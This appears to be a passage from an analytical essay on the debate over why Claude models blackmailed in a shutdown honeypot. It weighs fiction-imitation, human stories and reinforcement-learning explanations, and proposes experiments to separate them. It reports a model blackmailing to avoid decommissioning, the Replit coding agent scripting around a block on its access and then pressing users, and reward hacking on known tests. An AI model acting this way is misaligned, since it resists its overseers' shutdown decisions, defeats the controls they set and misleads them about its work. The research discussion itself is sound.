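The model's stated reasoning doesn't establish why it blackmailed. Kutasov and colleagues quote typical reasoning from a model that did so: decommissioning would end its ability to serve American interests, so it had to act. This is consistent with a drive to complete the task at any cost, but also with imitation of fictional machines, many of which justify themselves in the same way.

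Lermen also pointed out that the dilemma-advice data worked better than positive stories, and took this as evidence against the hyperstition account. The two results are hard to compare because the advice experiment used Claude Sonnet 4, which started at an average of 22% across three honeypots, while the document experiment started from a blackmail rate of 65%.

### The replies

One commenter replied that Lermen had treated two questions as one: why Claude blackmailed and how to fix it. Dilemma advice could be the best fix even if stories about AI were the cause. The commenter argued that the positive stories do provide evidence about the cause, because they show that expectations from pretraining affect behavior even after standard post-training, which makes Anthropic's explanation plausible. The commenter agreed that the research doesn't establish stories about misaligned AI as the cause,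 and guessed that role-play and the contrived scenario also had large effects.

Lermen replied that the results are evidence only in the sense that they are compatible with the theory, and that this isn't enough to justify believing it.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Suppose someone first thinks the three explanations are equally likely, and expects positive stories to reduce blackmail with a probability of 90% if AI villains were the source, 80% if human blackmailers were, and 70% if reinforcement learning was. Once they see the reduction, the probability they give to AI villains should rise from 33.3% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7), or 37.5%. These numbers are invented, but the change will be small whenever all three explanations predict the result fairly well. The result should have a much larger effect on someone who had thought that nothing a model learns from documents survives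 post-training.

Other commenters thought Lermen was reading too much into a social media post. One noted that the sentence about evil AI appeared in a reply to the message announcing the research, and took it for a speculative aside. Another said the thread linked first to the shorter public article, which seemed to contain no evidence on where the behavior came from, and linked to the full research post only in its last message. That would explain some of the confusion, although the full post contains no test of the claim either.

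A co-author of the study by Tice and colleagues, who also joined the discussion, considers self-fulfilling misalignment a real phenomenon but is unsure that it is the most important risk. The team did not make filtering a central recommendation because adding positive text had helped much more.

The dispute is heated partly because of what the claim implies about blame. Many people on X thought Anthropic was blaming science fiction writers and critics of AI. Lermen argued that, even if the causal claim were true, the company that trained a model on those texts would be responsible, since most of the writers had no idea that anyone would use their work that way. He is right that knowing what caused the behavior doesn't settle who is to blame for it. Several of his critics agreed that people should keep writing about the risks of AI and that filtering training data is the developers' job.

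### Does post-training swamp what came before?

People had the same argument in more general terms a year earlier. In June 2025, nostalgebraist published *the void*, a long essay on the character that AI assistants play, and commenters debated whether discussing AI risk makes models more dangerous. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic doubted that the effect was substantial. He wrote that such text would influence a base model's expectations, but that those would get "massively swamped by post-training".

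Hubinger sketched a toy model with a good persona and a bad one. More discussion of misalignment might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, where each bit doubles the odds, but post-training shifts them much further. Suppose the two personas start out equally likely and the discussion adds two bits in favor of the bad one. The odds are then 4 to 1, so the bad persona appears 80% of the time. If post-training then adds ten bits in favor of the good one, the discussion makes little difference, raising the bad persona's frequency from about 0.1% to about 0.4%.

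But this assumes that post-training affects behavior in every situation. If safety training covers only chats, those ten bits might not apply to a model working by itself with a company's email, and the bad persona would still appear 80% of the time. Hubinger also co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*, and the two positions are compatible on this reading, because post-training can outweigh pretraining where it applies while pretraining still determines behavior elsewhere.

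Sam Marks, who also co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*, was similarly skeptical in 2025. He thought that surrounding models with a hopeful story about AI might help a little, but expected post-training to provide most of the assurance. His first reason, which is close to Lermen's second explanation, was that developers can't check everything a model does, so they will sometimes reward bad behavior, such as writing code that passes only the known tests. Those rewards may undo a good character learned from text.

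Others in the thread thought the early influence would be harder to remove. Vivek Hebbar expected real training to differ so much from tidy odds calculations that the argument from optimization pressure would at best halve the worry. He suggested studying how well early biases survive later training. The commenter janus argued that post-training can transform the influence of earlier AI systems on a model but can't easily erase it. If developers punish a model for mentioning Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the model may learn to hide its resemblance to that persona. This example also shows that "internet text that portrays AI as evil" could cover news reports about a real chatbot and essays on AI safety, as well as science fiction.

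In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, argues that post-training shapes a model's alignment more than pretraining, which it calls a "minority influence." The group argues that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be and seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most people who write on the internet don't. It expects reinforcement learning on hard problems to become more influential and to produce a drive for success and power. Its example is a coding agent at the company Replit that edited a file against instructions. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the edit.

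One reader of that article objected that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining in situations far enough from those post-training covered. Anthropic later adopted essentially this explanation. The results in *Teaching Claude Why* partly support it, since a small amount of safety-focused post-training left most of the blackmail in place. They also showed that the benefit of added documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But that training pushed in the same direction as the documents, so the result doesn't show whether a bad expectation would survive training that pushes hard against it.

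### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The four-corpus design from the earlier example of villain fiction and dismissed workers would also suit this case. The texts to remove, separately and together, would be negative portrayals of AI and human stories about blackmail and about workers who fight dismissal. If Anthropic is right, removing the portrayals of AI should reduce blackmail much more than removing the human stories. If Lermen's first explanation is right, the reverse should happen. If only removing both has much effect, neither explanation is complete.

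A much cheaper experiment would give a base model the same emails and affair, but make the reader of the emails a clerk whom Kyle is about to dismiss, and have the model continue the story. If the clerk resorts to blackmail as often as the AI does, portrayals of evil AI aren't needed to explain the behavior. A much higher rate for the AI would favor Anthropic's account. The base models behind Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 would suit this experiment because Anthropic finished pretraining them before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data can't include it.

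Making the scenario less contrived would be less useful for telling the two explanations apart. Blackmail would probably become rarer, but both explanations predict that, since Anthropic also thinks the model is continuing a dramatic story.

Researchers could check Lermen's second explanation by running the blackmail test on saved copies of a model from before, during and after reinforcement learning on coding and other demanding tasks, with no safety training mixed in. Blackmail should be rare at first and increase during training if reinforcement learning created the drive, but common from the start if the behavior came from pretraining.

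Anthropic's results already include the first point on that curve. In the experiment with more than 300 million tokens of documents, the model that got no documents had been pretrained and then fine-tuned with supervision on general chats, without reinforcement learning, and it still blackmailed more than 60% of the time. This is the best evidence in the post against Lermen's second explanation, although Kutasov and colleagues don't present it that way. Its weakness is that the chats came from a production run of reinforcement learning, so the model could have picked up some of the drive by imitating them. Repeating the test with chats written by people would remove that possibility. Even then, reinforcement learning might have added to the blackmail in Opus 4, which was a different model with a higher rate.
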